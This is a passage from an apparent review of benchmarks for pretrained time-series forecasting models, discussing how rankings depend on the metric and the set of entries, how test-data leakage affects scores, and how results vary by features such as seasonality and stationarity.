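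Both numbers depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), which introduces a language model that also forecasts, added its model to the 133 complete entries on GIFT-Eval, checked on 23 September 2026. The average rank of the leading entry, an ensemble called STRIDE + Synapse, went from 15.124 to 15.412. An entry drops one place on each task where the new model beats it, so the increase of 0.288 means that the new model beat the leader on 28 of the 97 tasks.

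Adding a model can even reverse the order of two models that it doesn't resemble. Suppose A has an average rank of 2.0 and B of 2.1, and a new model beats A on 60 percent of tasks and B on 40 percent. The averages become 2.6 and 2.5, so B moves ahead. Skill scores avoid this problem because each depends only on the model and the baseline.

The leader of GIFT-Eval has an average rank of 15.4 among 134 entries, which is equivalent to a win rate of 89 percent. On average, about 14 other entries beat it on a task, and many of them are closely related to one another.

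Win rates ignore the size of a win. If a model's error is 1 percent lower than a rival's on nine tasks and twice as high on the tenth, its win rate against that rival is 90 percent, but its geometric mean error is 6 percent higher. In fev-bench, automatic exponential smoothing has a higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast by scaled quantile loss (33.0 percent compared with 19.6 percent), but its skill score is −26.8 percent. Its skill score by MASE is +2.3 percent, so the negative score probably comes from a few tasks where its predicted ranges were wildly wrong.

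### Resampling the tasks

A ranking over 100 tasks might change with a different 100. Shchur and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate how much. They put the errors in a table with one row per task and one column per model, then draw 100 rows at random with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. They compute one model's win rate and skill score against another on the drawn rows and repeat the process 1,000 times. The range of the middle 95 percent of results is the confidence interval. Each draw uses the same tasks for both models, so a hard task doesn't count against only one of them.

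If the interval for a win rate includes 50 percent, or the interval for a skill score includes zero, the results don't establish which model is better. With 100 unrelated tasks, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a model needs to beat the other on about 60 tasks for the interval to exclude 50 percent.

The table shows selected results from a comparison of 21 models, evaluated by scaled quantile loss. Runtime is the median over tasks and includes any training.

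| Model | Win rate | Skill score | Seconds per 100 series | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | **91.4%** | **47.3%** | 0.8 | 0 |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | **0.2** | 0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 1.9 | 0 |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% | 109.4 | 1 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 38.9% | 0.3 | 0 |
| TFT, a Transformer trained on each dataset | 51.4% | 32.2% | 828.8 | 0 |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | 146.9 | 4 |
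| CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model | 34.4% | 23.0% | 29.5 | 0 |
| Exponential smoothing | 33.0% | −26.8% | 3.5 | 3 |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% | 0.5 | 0 |

Shchur and colleagues find that Chronos-2 is significantly ahead of every other model, while the intervals of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap heavily. The gaps in skill score explain this. Chronos-2's error is 8.2 percent below TiRex's (mean ratios of 0.527 and 0.574), but TiRex's is only 0.7 percent below that of TimesFM-2.5. If two models' errors typically differ by about 10 percent on a task, in either direction, the average difference over 100 tasks has a margin of about 2 percent on each side, which is enough to confirm a gap of 8 percent but not one of 0.7 percent. By MASE, TimesFM-2.5 has a higher skill score than TiRex, 30.2 against 30.0 percent.

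These intervals are probably too narrow. Like the sign test, the bootstrap treats the tasks as independent, but the four ETT tasks use data from the same electrical transformers. If the 100 tasks carried only as much information as 50 unrelated ones, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. They also capture only the variation from drawing other tasks of the same kinds, so they don't apply to data unlike any in the benchmark.

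Shchur and colleagues also checked whether the most common kinds of data decide the ranking. Giving each domain the same total weight hardly changed it. Giving each group of frequencies the same weight left the top three unchanged, but the statistical ensemble's win rate rose from 45.5 to 52.7 percent and TFT's fell from 51.4 to 45.5 percent, so the two changed places. The ensemble's higher win rate fits the M competitions, where averages of simple methods did best on monthly, quarterly and yearly series.

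### Runtime and failed runs

The pretrained models ran on a graphics processor and the statistical ones on a 16-core server, so the runtimes are only roughly comparable. The differences are still large enough to matter when there are many series. At the median rates, forecasting the 30,490 product-store series of M5 once would take the statistical ensemble about 12 hours and Chronos-2 about four minutes. For a firm with 100 series, the ensemble would take about two and a half minutes, which is no obstacle.

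When a model fails on a task, fev-bench gives it the seasonal naive forecast's score for that task. The statistical ensemble exceeded the six-hour time limit on four tasks, and TabPFN-TS, which applies a network pretrained on tabular data, ran out of memory on one. If the ensemble had done as well on those four tasks as on the rest, its skill score would be about 21.5 percent instead of 20.7 percent, so the failures explain little of its low ranking.

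To save time, fev-bench gave the statistical models only the last 1,000 values of each series and a season of at most 200 steps, which may have hurt the ensemble more. A day has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so the ensemble could not use a daily cycle on 13 tasks. Suppose it tied the seasonal naive forecast on those tasks but could have matched Chronos-2's average without these limits. Its skill score would then rise to about 27 percent, still far below 47 percent. The weak baseline therefore doesn't explain the pretrained models' whole lead in fev-bench, though that lead is probably smaller than the table suggests.

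### Who leads, and among which entries

Which model leads depends on which entries are counted. Across all entries on GIFT-Eval on 23 September 2026, STRIDE + Synapse had the best average rank, followed by EXAONE Forecast Agent. Among single pretrained models that forecast zero-shot, TimesFM-3 led both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench in September. Mistral reported on 15 October that its new model, Timestral, had overtaken TimesFM-3 on both.

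The September figures come from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), which announces the t0-beta model and lists the top five on each leaderboard.

| Model | Developer | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | **0.4557** | **0.6668** | **48.7%** |
| PatchTST-FM | IBM | 0.4672 | 0.6846 | Not in top five |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 0.4738 | 0.6865 | 46.7% |
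| Toto 2.0, largest version | Datadog | 0.4759 | 0.6956 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 0.4781 | 0.6973 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | Not in top five | Not in top five | 47.3% |

The GIFT-Eval figures are mean ratios of each model's error to that of the seasonal naive forecast. On GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3's CRPS is 2.5 percent below that of IBM's model, and on fev-bench its error is 2.7 percent below Chronos-2's. The third, fourth and fifth models on GIFT-Eval are within 1 percent of each other. The table gives no confidence intervals. If the margin of error is about 2 percent, as in the illustration above, TimesFM-3's lead barely exceeds it and the order of the next few models is uncertain.

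Chronos-2 places second on fev-bench but below fifth on GIFT-Eval. Shchur and Ansari led the work on fev-bench and also developed Chronos-2. The benchmark favors models that can use covariates, which Chronos-2 can do and most older pretrained models can't. That is a fair thing to test, since shops and power companies do have such inputs, but a model's rank on fev-bench partly measures whether it can use covariates at all.

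### What the makers' announcements compare

Google announced TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* reports the best average rank among pretrained models on three leaderboards, and compares the model with Chronos-2, Toto 2.0 and Google's own TimesFM-2.5. The comparison leaves out the ensembles and agents at the top of GIFT-Eval, and it predates IBM's model by nine days. The summary describes TimesFM-3 as "significantly outperforming other forecasting models across major benchmarks", which is strong wording for leads of 2 to 4 percent over the next best models in the September table. The model also has a non-commercial licence, according to its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, and leaderboards don't show that restriction.

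IBM Research's *IBM releases SOTA Granite Time Series PatchTST-FM-r2 model with commercial-friendly license* (9 September 2026) describes the model as state of the art (SOTA). In the September table, it is second to TimesFM-3 on GIFT-Eval, so the claim does not hold for all pretrained models. It does hold within that table if the comparison excludes TimesFM-3 because of its licence, which is a sensible restriction for a business.

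IBM stated such filters explicitly in earlier claims. In April 2026, IBM Research placed its FlowState model at the top of GIFT-Eval for single-value forecasts among zero-shot, replicable models without leakage. It also placed the predecessor of PatchTST-FM-r2 at the top for range forecasts, but among replicable, non-agentic models without leakage, so the two claims use different sets of competitors. IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card* ranked that predecessor "among the top 5" replicable zero-shot models as of 25 March 2026.

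Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reports that a model with 209 million parameters, about two-thirds as many as TimesFM-3, ranks first on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and the newer benchmark TIME. The results come from one version of the model without ensembling, and the comparison again covers only pretrained zero-shot models. The text gives no confidence intervals. Mistral had submitted its results to the GIFT-Eval and TIME leaderboards but does not mention submitting them to fev-bench.

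Even the number of competitors depends on the filter. Mistral counts 83 comparable pretrained zero-shot entries on GIFT-Eval in October. In *TAFSUT*, Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026) introduce a model from Huawei and count 61 zero-shot entries in data from 24 November. Their model ranks fourth on GIFT-Eval for single-value forecasts, fifth for forecasts of a range and eighth on fev-bench, but they trained a separate version for each benchmark, so no single model holds all three places. *TW3Cast* (2026), which combines lightly fine-tuned pretrained models, reports 129 complete entries of all kinds on 14 September, four fewer than TeeMoE's developers found nine days later. TW3Cast's developers date every position they report. Any claim about these leaderboards needs a date, as well as the filter and the measure that produced the rank.

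### A global score and one kind of series

A skill score is an average, so very different results can produce the same score. A model with an error ratio of 0.30 on half of the tasks and 0.93 on the other half has a geometric mean ratio of $\sqrt{0.30\times 0.93}\approx 0.53$, or a skill score of 47 percent, the same as Chronos-2's. For a user whose series resemble those in the second half, the model would reduce error by only 7 percent compared with repeating last season's values.

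Neupane's test on the Erbil homes shows a gap of this kind. Chronos-2 has a MASE skill score of 35.5 percent on fev-bench, but in Erbil it beat the seasonal naive forecast by only 22 to 25 percent at horizons of up to a week. A buyer relying on the global score would have chosen a good model but overestimated its gain in Erbil.

A leaderboard gain can also disappear on a particular series. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) report in *t0* that t0-beta improved on its smaller predecessor, t0-alpha, by 4.1 percent on GIFT-Eval and by 4.5 points of skill on fev-bench. But when a researcher at Macrocosm tested both models on 29 months of hourly Texas electricity prices, each had 38 percent less error than a baseline built on past prices.

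The ranking of models can also change with the type of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts GIFT-Eval's series into eight structural types. TimesFM-3 has the lowest error on most of them, but on one type, at medium horizons, Chronos-2's error is 14 percent lower than TimesFM-3's (0.608 against 0.710, both relative to the seasonal naive forecast). A high rank also doesn't guarantee good forecasts of simple series. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Stein (2026) found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto often gave poor zero-shot forecasts of plain trends and regular cycles.

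Both benchmarks also publish results for each task, so a retailer can compute the skill score on fev-bench's 20 retail datasets alone. That score is less precise, because an average over 20 tasks has a margin of error more than twice as wide as one over 100, and several of the 20 come from the same shops. Gaps of 2 or 3 percent between leading models can't be distinguished from noise with so few tasks. When scores are that close, users may reasonably choose a model based on whether its licence allows commercial use, whether it supports the covariates they have, or its size. For example, TiRex-2 has 82.5 million parameters and the largest Toto 2.0 has 2.45 billion, but their CRPS on GIFT-Eval differs by less than half a percent.

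## Test data that pretrained models have already seen

A zero-shot score measures forecasting skill only if the model has not seen the test values in training. Many series in GIFT-Eval and fev-bench come from public collections that developers also use to train their models, so a model may have trained on the values it has to forecast. It may also have trained on other series from the same months, which can reveal what happened during the test period. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, call the first problem direct leakage and the second indirect leakage.

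### One model's training data, another model's test

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models that appeared at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. They found 401 datasets and recorded whether each team had used them for pretraining, for fine-tuning with a later part held out for testing, or only for zero-shot tests. Only 6 percent of the datasets, about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. A zero-shot ranking of all 22 models would have to rely on those. More datasets are available for comparing two models, because only those two must not have seen the data.

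Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Lag-Llama's training data also include some of the ETT datasets from the long-horizon benchmark.

Checking for overlap by name does not work, because collectors rename and rescale data. The Electricity dataset is also known as ECL, and Elecdemand is part of the Australian electricity dataset with its values divided by 1,000. Different datasets can also look the same. Two collections have a 2015 ride-share dataset that cites the same source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides. Comparing the values can also fail. Chronos was trained on solar power from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests on Alabama's solar power at intervals from ten minutes to a week. The ten-minute values don't appear in the five-minute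 data but can be computed from it. TiRex and Toto were trained without the solar data as a precaution.

### How much direct leakage lowers the error

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that accidentally included data a model had trained on. In one energy study, Chronos had an sMAPE of 4.9 on Spanish data from its own training set, compared with 8.1 for the best model that had not been pretrained. Nobody knows how Chronos would have done if it hadn't seen the data. In another benchmark, three of the test sets had been in some models' training data. Meyer and colleagues write that these models' MSE was 47 to 184 percent lower than that of the best models that hadn't seen the data, but an error can't be more than 100 percent lower. They probably mean that the other models' errors were 47 to 184 percent higher, which would make the errors of the models that had seen the data 32 to 65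 percent lower. On the datasets without leaks, the best pretrained model led by 0.3 to 14 percent.

Aksu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test when they built GIFT-Eval. They trained a version of Salesforce's Moirai model on data that did not overlap with the benchmark and compared it with the released version, which had trained on some of the test datasets. The table shows some of the results as percentage errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1.

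| Test data and horizon | Small model, leaked | Small model, clean | Large model, leaked | Large model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, 5-minute, medium | 0.75 | 0.77 | **0.33** | 0.85 |
| M_DENSE traffic, hourly, short | 0.73 | 0.70 | **0.53** | 0.71 |
| SZ_TAXI traffic, 15-minute, medium | 0.65 | **0.60** | 0.71 | **0.60** |
| M_DENSE traffic, daily, short | 0.58 | **0.53** | 0.67 | 0.63 |
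| Restaurant visits, daily, short | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Product sales, daily, short | **0.50** | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Meyer and colleagues average these results and report that leakage lowered the relative error by 0.04 for the small model, 0.13 for the medium-sized one and 0.34 for the large one. They conclude that larger models gain more from having seen the test data. This is plausible, since a larger network can memorise more, but the averages overstate the effect because they cover only the four datasets with three horizons each. They leave out the daily datasets, where the leaked model did about as well as the clean one or worse.

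Nearly two-thirds of the large model's gain also comes from three of its 12 comparisons, in which the clean model did worse than the seasonal naive forecast. Two of the three have identical figures because the GIFT-Eval paper lists the same numbers for hourly Seattle traffic at medium and long horizons as for M_DENSE at short and medium horizons. This is evidently a copying error. The two versions of Moirai trained on different collections, so differences in the rest of their training data may explain some of the gap. The clearest sign of memorisation is the Seattle result, where the large model's error falls by 61 percent and the small model's by only 3 percent.

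### A crash learned from another index

Leakage can happen indirectly, even when the training and test sets share no data. In early 2020, the pandemic hit stock markets around the world at almost the same time. A model trained on Germany's DAX index through 2020 has learned the shape of that crash, which forecasters in January 2020 did not know. It can use that information to forecast the American S&P 500 for the same weeks, even if it never trained on the S&P 500.

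Meyer and colleagues tested this by training a small Transformer from scratch on two versions of a dataset. Both contained 484 series, most of them unrelated to finance, and seven stock indices that were not in the test. The indices stopped in December 2019 in one version and ran through December 2020 in the other. The team forecast the S&P 500 for 2020 with ten random seeds per version. Up to 1 May, the average MAE was 217 index points without the 2020 index data and 190 with it, or 12 percent less, and the added data reduced the error in eight of the ten pairs of runs. After 1 May the errors were nearly equal, at 108.3 and 108.7.

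A paired t-test on the ten published pairs gives p ≈ 0.03, so the gap is probably not due to random seeds. But all ten pairs come from one crash and one index, so they are not enough to estimate how large the effect usually is. Meyer and colleagues expect large pretrained models to be more susceptible, because they can memorise more and train on more related series, but acknowledge that nobody has measured this in the models people actually use.

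Rodrigo and Ortiz found a stronger effect in a 2024 experiment, which Meyer and colleagues describe. They forecast ridership on the Madrid metro using training data that covered the city's buses, trains and roads. The MAE on the metro was 248 when those series continued through the test period and 439 when they stopped before it. All these series respond to the same holidays and weather, so the 43 percent drop in error is close to the largest that this kind of leakage can produce.

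### When later data make forecasts worse

Leakage does not always lower forecast error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, 2026) used small versions of Chronos and TimesFM that other researchers had trained on stock returns, with a separate model for each year-end cutoff. For a forecast made in January 2010, for example, they could compare a model trained through 2009 with models trained through 2010, 2011 and 2012, all given the same past returns as input.

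Among models trained on American returns, versions whose training data ended before the forecast were more accurate than versions trained on later data in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The benchmark was a forecast that repeats the average past return. On average, adding a year of training data from before the forecast origin reduced the squared error by 0.7 percent of the benchmark's error, while adding the next year, which came after the origin, raised it by 5.7 percent.

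The arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let $e$ be the error of the original forecast (the actual value minus the forecast) and $d$ the amount by which the later model changes that forecast. The mean squared error then changes by

$$\overline{(e-d)^2}-\overline{e^2}=\overline{d^2}-2\,\overline{e\,d}.$$

The change helps only if $2\,\overline{ed}$ is larger than $\overline{d^2}$, so the revisions must go in the right direction often enough to offset their size. In the American data, the revisions were large but mostly unrelated to the errors. In 28 percent of months, one of the models reversed its prediction of whether the market would rise or fall.

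When the training data covered many countries, the later models forecast American returns slightly better, by a median of 1.4 percent of the benchmark's error, so the result depends on the training data. It also comes from monthly returns, which are nearly unpredictable, and from small models that cannot memorise much. It may not hold for a large model that has seen a regular traffic series, as in the Seattle example. Because leakage can help one model and hurt another, subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of the affected models would not correct a ranking.

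### Splitting by time, by series or by both

Meyer and colleagues draw three ways to separate training data from test data. The Erbil homes from Neupane's study can illustrate them.

| Split | Training data | Test data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time | All 38 homes until June 2024 | The same homes afterwards | How well will the model forecast homes it already knows? |
| By series | 30 homes for all five years | The other eight homes | How well does the model handle homes it has never met? |
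| By both | 30 homes until June 2024 | The other eight homes afterwards | How well will the model forecast new homes in the future? |

The split by series allows indirect leakage, because the 30 training homes went through the same cold spells as the eight test homes. Most tests of pretrained models split by series, often with only one forecast origin per series, so they give little evidence of how stable the results are over time. The results also depend heavily on which datasets the tester holds out. According to *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, a tester could make any one of 46 percent of the compared models look best by picking four convenient datasets.

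A split by time works for one group of homes with a common end date, but it can fail when a model trains on many datasets. If each dataset keeps its own last tenth for testing, the training part of a dataset that ends in 2021 covers the test period of one that ends in 2016. To prevent this, all series must share the same cutoff date. Only a split by both series and time matches what developers promise, good forecasts of unfamiliar series in the future. Meyer and colleagues find that such splits are still uncommon.

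### Separate training data, flags and cutoff dates

GIFT-Eval's first protection against leakage is a pretraining collection of 88 datasets, with about 230 billion values and no overlap with the test data. A developer who trains only on this collection avoids direct leakage. But developers don't have to use it, and the released versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai that Aksu and colleagues tested in 2024 had all been trained on data that partly overlapped with the test data. Moirai's successor was trained partly on 2.15 million private series from Salesforce's own systems, according to *Moirai 2.0* (2025). Such data are unlikely to be in a public test set, but outsiders cannot check them.

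Using different datasets for training and testing also does not prevent indirect leakage. Several models, including Moirai and Toto, were trained on Melbourne weather from 2010 to 2021 and tested on pedestrian counts from the same city in April 2020. Meyer and colleagues describe this as a possible leak but did not measure whether it had any effect.

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench also flag models whose training data overlap the test data. Readers can use the flags to filter a leaderboard, as the Moirai 2.0 paper does by comparing its model only with reproducible models without leakage. But a flag's reliability depends on how well the developer knows the training data, and the solar example shows how hard overlap is to establish. The paper on Sundial, another pretrained model, reports removing overlaps with GIFT-Eval but doesn't list them. A yes-or-no flag also doesn't show how many test datasets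 leaked.

A third defence is to train on data that end before a fixed date and test on later data. This stops both kinds of leakage, and Chen and colleagues could run their comparison only because models with known cutoffs existed. Meyer and colleagues object to one universal date because it would keep every model from learning recent patterns. They would let developers train on anything and have the benchmark supply new test data from after every compared model's training data ends. But each new model then moves the start of the test period forward. If a model trained on data through September 2026 joined a comparison in December, only two or three monthly values would remain for testing.

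### TempusBench and the problem of reused datasets

In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for reusing old datasets such as M3, many of which lack basic information such as variable names and have ended up in training data. They write that every pretrained model on GIFT-Eval except Moirai 2.0 had trained on test data. This is probably too strong, because Moirai's developers compared their model with others that they considered free of leakage.

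They report that no openly released model had trained on any of the 73 datasets in their own benchmark. Many of the datasets come from public pages on Kaggle and from FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They include stock prices from 2005 to 2017 and air pollution in Madrid from 2001 to 2022, so this choice may prevent direct leakage but not indirect leakage. TiRex had the highest average win rate on single series by MASE, at 75 percent. Theta, a statistical baseline, ranked 52nd of 53 models, behind the seasonal naive forecast, which suggests that it was badly configured.

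Goktas and colleagues expect developers to add these datasets to their training data eventually. They are therefore working on tests that keep changing, using newly generated artificial series and real data that are updated over time, such as monthly inflation.

### Thirteen methods on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, built a test close to the one Meyer and colleagues asked for. They fixed the forecast origin at 1 January 2026 and collected later data from public services for Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates. They compared six pretrained models with four statistical methods and three models trained on each group of series. The table gives the best average MASE in each category.

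| Group (number of series) | Seasonal naive | Best statistical method | Best model trained on the group | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily (500) | 1.080 | 0.928 | 0.870 | **0.689** |
| Wikipedia, weekly (500) | 1.642 | 1.499 | 1.202 | **1.073** |
| Wikipedia, monthly (500) | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.786 | **0.620** |
| Weather, hourly (300) | 1.359 | 1.191 | 1.093 | **1.043** |
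| Air quality, hourly (379) | 1.142 | 1.024 | 0.903 | **0.895** |
| Electricity, hourly (46) | 1.443 | **1.045** | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily (29) | 2.405 | 2.405 | 2.539 | **2.390** |

On clean data, pretrained models had the best average rank on five groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, but the best pretrained models were not significantly worse. On exchange rates, no method differed significantly from any other. A news report in September 2026 said that pretrained models only matched naive forecasts on clean data, but this is true only of the exchange rates.

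Some of the five wins are more convincing than others. On air quality, Chronos-2 beat the best statistical method by 13 percent but beat N-BEATS, which was trained on the same group, by only 1 percent. The Wikipedia wins are much larger. On monthly data, the closest rival was Theta, which trailed by 17 percent, and on the other Wikipedia data Chronos-2 beat the closest rival by 11 to 21 percent. The comparison does not include an average of statistical methods, which would probably have been a stronger rival.

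Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrongly state that every model was public before the test period began. Google announced TimesFM-3 later, on 31 August 2026. The evidence that this model had not seen the test data is its training cutoff, which was November 2023 according to Google's documentation. The paper's conclusions do not depend on TimesFM-3, because its predecessor did almost as well, with a MASE of 0.695 on daily Wikipedia data.

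Using a single forecast origin is a bigger weakness. The hourly forecasts cover 48 hours, so the weather, air quality and electricity results all come from 1 and 2 January, and electricity use is unusual on 1 January because it is a public holiday. The exchange rate forecasts cover one two-week period, and all 29 rates involve the euro, so they provide far fewer than 29 independent tests. Theta's win and the tie on exchange rates could both change with another start date.

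The pretrained models also estimated uncertainty poorly. Their 80 percent prediction intervals contained 71 to 75 percent of outcomes on average across the seven groups, while Theta's contained 89 percent.

### Familiar kinds of data

The largest gains were on Wikipedia data, which also make up most of TimesFM's training data, at about 100 billion values. The test values were new, but a model trained on years of page views has learned how interest in a page typically rises and fades. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that testing only on data from after a cutoff date does not remove this familiarity, whatever date is chosen.

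To check whether Wikipedia data are simply easy for all pretrained models, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series. On average, the TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks above the Chronos models on Wikipedia series but only 0.09 ranks above them on the rest. The difference is statistically clear but small, and on monthly page views, which TimesFM also trained on, Chronos-2 ranked ahead of TimesFM-3. TimesFM might also be better at series with sudden bursts for reasons unrelated to its training data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their explanation a hypothesis, and testing it would require developers to disclose what their models trained on.

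Pretraining on web traffic gives a model a lasting advantage for someone who forecasts web traffic. But the model's score on this data is misleading when a developer uses it as evidence that the model will do well on a new kind of data. Holding out whole domains would test that, though a benchmark's designers can only do so if they know which domains each model has seen.

Another test supports the view that the lead of pretrained models shrinks on some clean data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) forecasts 101 monthly American economic series over the 18 months from January 2025, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, followed by TiRex and a combination of methods at 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The only significant difference was that TimesFM-3 beat the seasonal naive forecast. An earlier TimesFM had done much better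 on M4, which was in its training data, but leakage is not the only difference between the two tests. The economic series are few, move together and mostly follow steady trends, which suits ARIMA.

Tests on recent data still differ from real forecasting because the outcomes already exist when the researchers run the models. The model cannot have seen them, but the researchers can, and they may keep the set-up that happens to work best. For this reason, *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which compares models on the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, does not describe its test on data from after the models' release as a live evaluation. The study also uses a scheduled job that issues each 96-hour forecast while most of those hours are still in the future.

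## What an average error hides: tests by type of series and by fault

Clean test data make a score more trustworthy, but the score is still an average over thousands of forecasts. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that researchers on the long-horizon benchmark have come to treat a lower average MSE as the goal of forecasting. In their example results table, three methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps. These figures do not show whether one method follows the trend better, reproduces the daily cycle more accurately or detects a turning point sooner.

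Mean squared error (MSE) can favour the less useful forecast. Suppose electricity demand over six hours is 10, 10, 10, 20, 10 and 10. A flat forecast of 10 misses the peak and has an MSE of 100/6, or about 17. A forecast that puts the peak one hour late is wrong by 10 in two of the six hours, so its MSE is 200/6, or about 33. An operator who has to arrange spare capacity for the peak would prefer the second forecast.

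Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto add cases in which people want a forecast to ignore part of the data. A model may treat a sudden jump as an anomaly and smooth over it, which raises its MSE but may suit an analyst who cares about the trend. Traders find trends with moving averages, which do not minimise forecast error. These examples show that a forecast with higher error can be more useful, but not how often this happens. A better-chosen measure also removes some of the problem. For example, the operator above could score forecasts of each day's maximum.

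Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose judging forecasts by how close they are to the actual values, whether they preserve trend and seasonality, and how useful they are for decisions. They also want papers to show how errors vary between test windows, since a few windows with sudden shifts can produce much of the average error.

### TIME: results by measured features

Benchmarks usually break results down by domain, such as energy or retail, but two traffic series can behave very differently, and a traffic series can resemble an electricity series. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore built TIME, a benchmark that groups series by measured features. Its 98 tasks come from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, partly to avoid data that models had trained on. The datasets include ocean currents, free spaces in Singapore's car parks, port traffic and influenza cases.

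A program first repairs timestamps and flags a series if too many values are missing, if its five most common values make up at least half of it, or if a statistical test finds no link between successive values. It also replaces any value more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median, a limit wide enough to keep most genuine spikes. The researchers then review the flagged series with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. They drop car-park series that nearly duplicate one another but keep economic indicators that move together, because such links are normal in an economy.

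Horizons also depend on what the forecast is for. Car park use follows a weekly pattern, so its longest horizon is a week of 15-minute readings. Hourly wind forecasts stop at a week because the weather is too chaotic beyond that.

One of the quality rules may remove a common kind of business data. The program flags series with few distinct values, such as the daily sales of a shop product that usually sells zero, one or two units. TIME's sales data consist of national vehicle sales, one retailer's daily total and simulated orders grouped by customer and by city. Results on TIME are therefore weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the slow-moving products that dominated M5.

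To measure the features, Qiao and colleagues split each series into a slowly changing trend $T$, a repeating seasonal part $S$ and a remainder $R$, using a standard procedure called STL. The strength of the trend is

$$F_{\text{trend}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(T+R)}\right).$$

If the trend has a variance of 3 and a remainder unrelated to it has a variance of 1, the trend strength is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Seasonal strength uses $S$ in place of $T$. Four more features measure how straight the trend is, how alike the seasonal cycles are, whether neighbouring values of the remainder are related, and how irregular the whole series is. Each of these six features splits the series into two groups, those above the median and the rest. A seventh feature is a yes-or-no test of whether the series is stationary, meaning it keeps returning to a stable level.

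The table gives the MASE of seven of the 12 pretrained models, relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The first column of results averages over tasks, and the others over individual series.

| Model | All tasks | Stationary | Not stationary | Strong season | Weak season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | **0.662** | **0.605** | 0.615 | **0.565** | **0.654** |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.669 | 0.626 | **0.612** | 0.588 | 0.664 |
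| TiRex | 0.683 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Toto | 0.698 | 0.668 | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.703 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.621 | 0.677 |
| TimesFM-1.0 | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.768 | 0.732 |
| Moirai, first version | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.739 | 0.846 | 0.718 |

Toto ranks third on non-stationary series and sixth on stationary ones, where TimesFM-2.0, not shown here, is also ahead of it. Chronos-2, by contrast, has the lowest MASE in 13 of the 14 groups, and TimesFM-2.5 leads the other by half a percent. For a buyer, seasonal strength is more informative than the ranking. The worst of the 12 models has an error 50 percent above the best on strongly seasonal series but only 12 percent above it on weakly seasonal ones, where the choice of model therefore matters much less.

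The groups have two technical faults. First, Qiao and colleagues by default calculate the features from the test period, which a forecaster has not seen, so someone choosing a model would have to assume that the past has the same features as the future. Second, the measure of trend straightness is positive for rising trends and negative for falling ones, so a steadily falling series gets a low value and is grouped with series that have no straight trend.

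The more serious problem is that a few sources dominate the averages. One Australian ocean-monitoring system supplies 13 of the 50 datasets and 39 of the 98 tasks, which gives it about 40 percent of the weight in the overall ranking. The feature-group results average over series rather than tasks, and about 4,700 of the 6,625 series measure processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These series come from about 1,560 virtual machines, with separate series for each machine's average, minimum and maximum. The feature groups were meant to apply across domains, but most of their weight comes from cloud computing. Qiao and colleagues note that the ranking depends on whether one averages over tasks or series, and leave open which is better.

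### QuitoBench: eight equal groups

To deal with uneven data, *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes about the same number of series of each type. It uses 1,290 five-channel records of request traffic to the applications of Alipay, a Chinese payment service. The records cover nine business areas, including finance, advertising and risk control. Xue, Zhu and colleagues work at or with Ant Group, which runs Alipay.

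They measure trend and seasonal strength with the same formulas as TIME and add forecastability, which depends on how a series divides its variation among $K$ frequencies. If frequency $k$ carries the share $p_k$, then

$$F=1-H,\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k .$$

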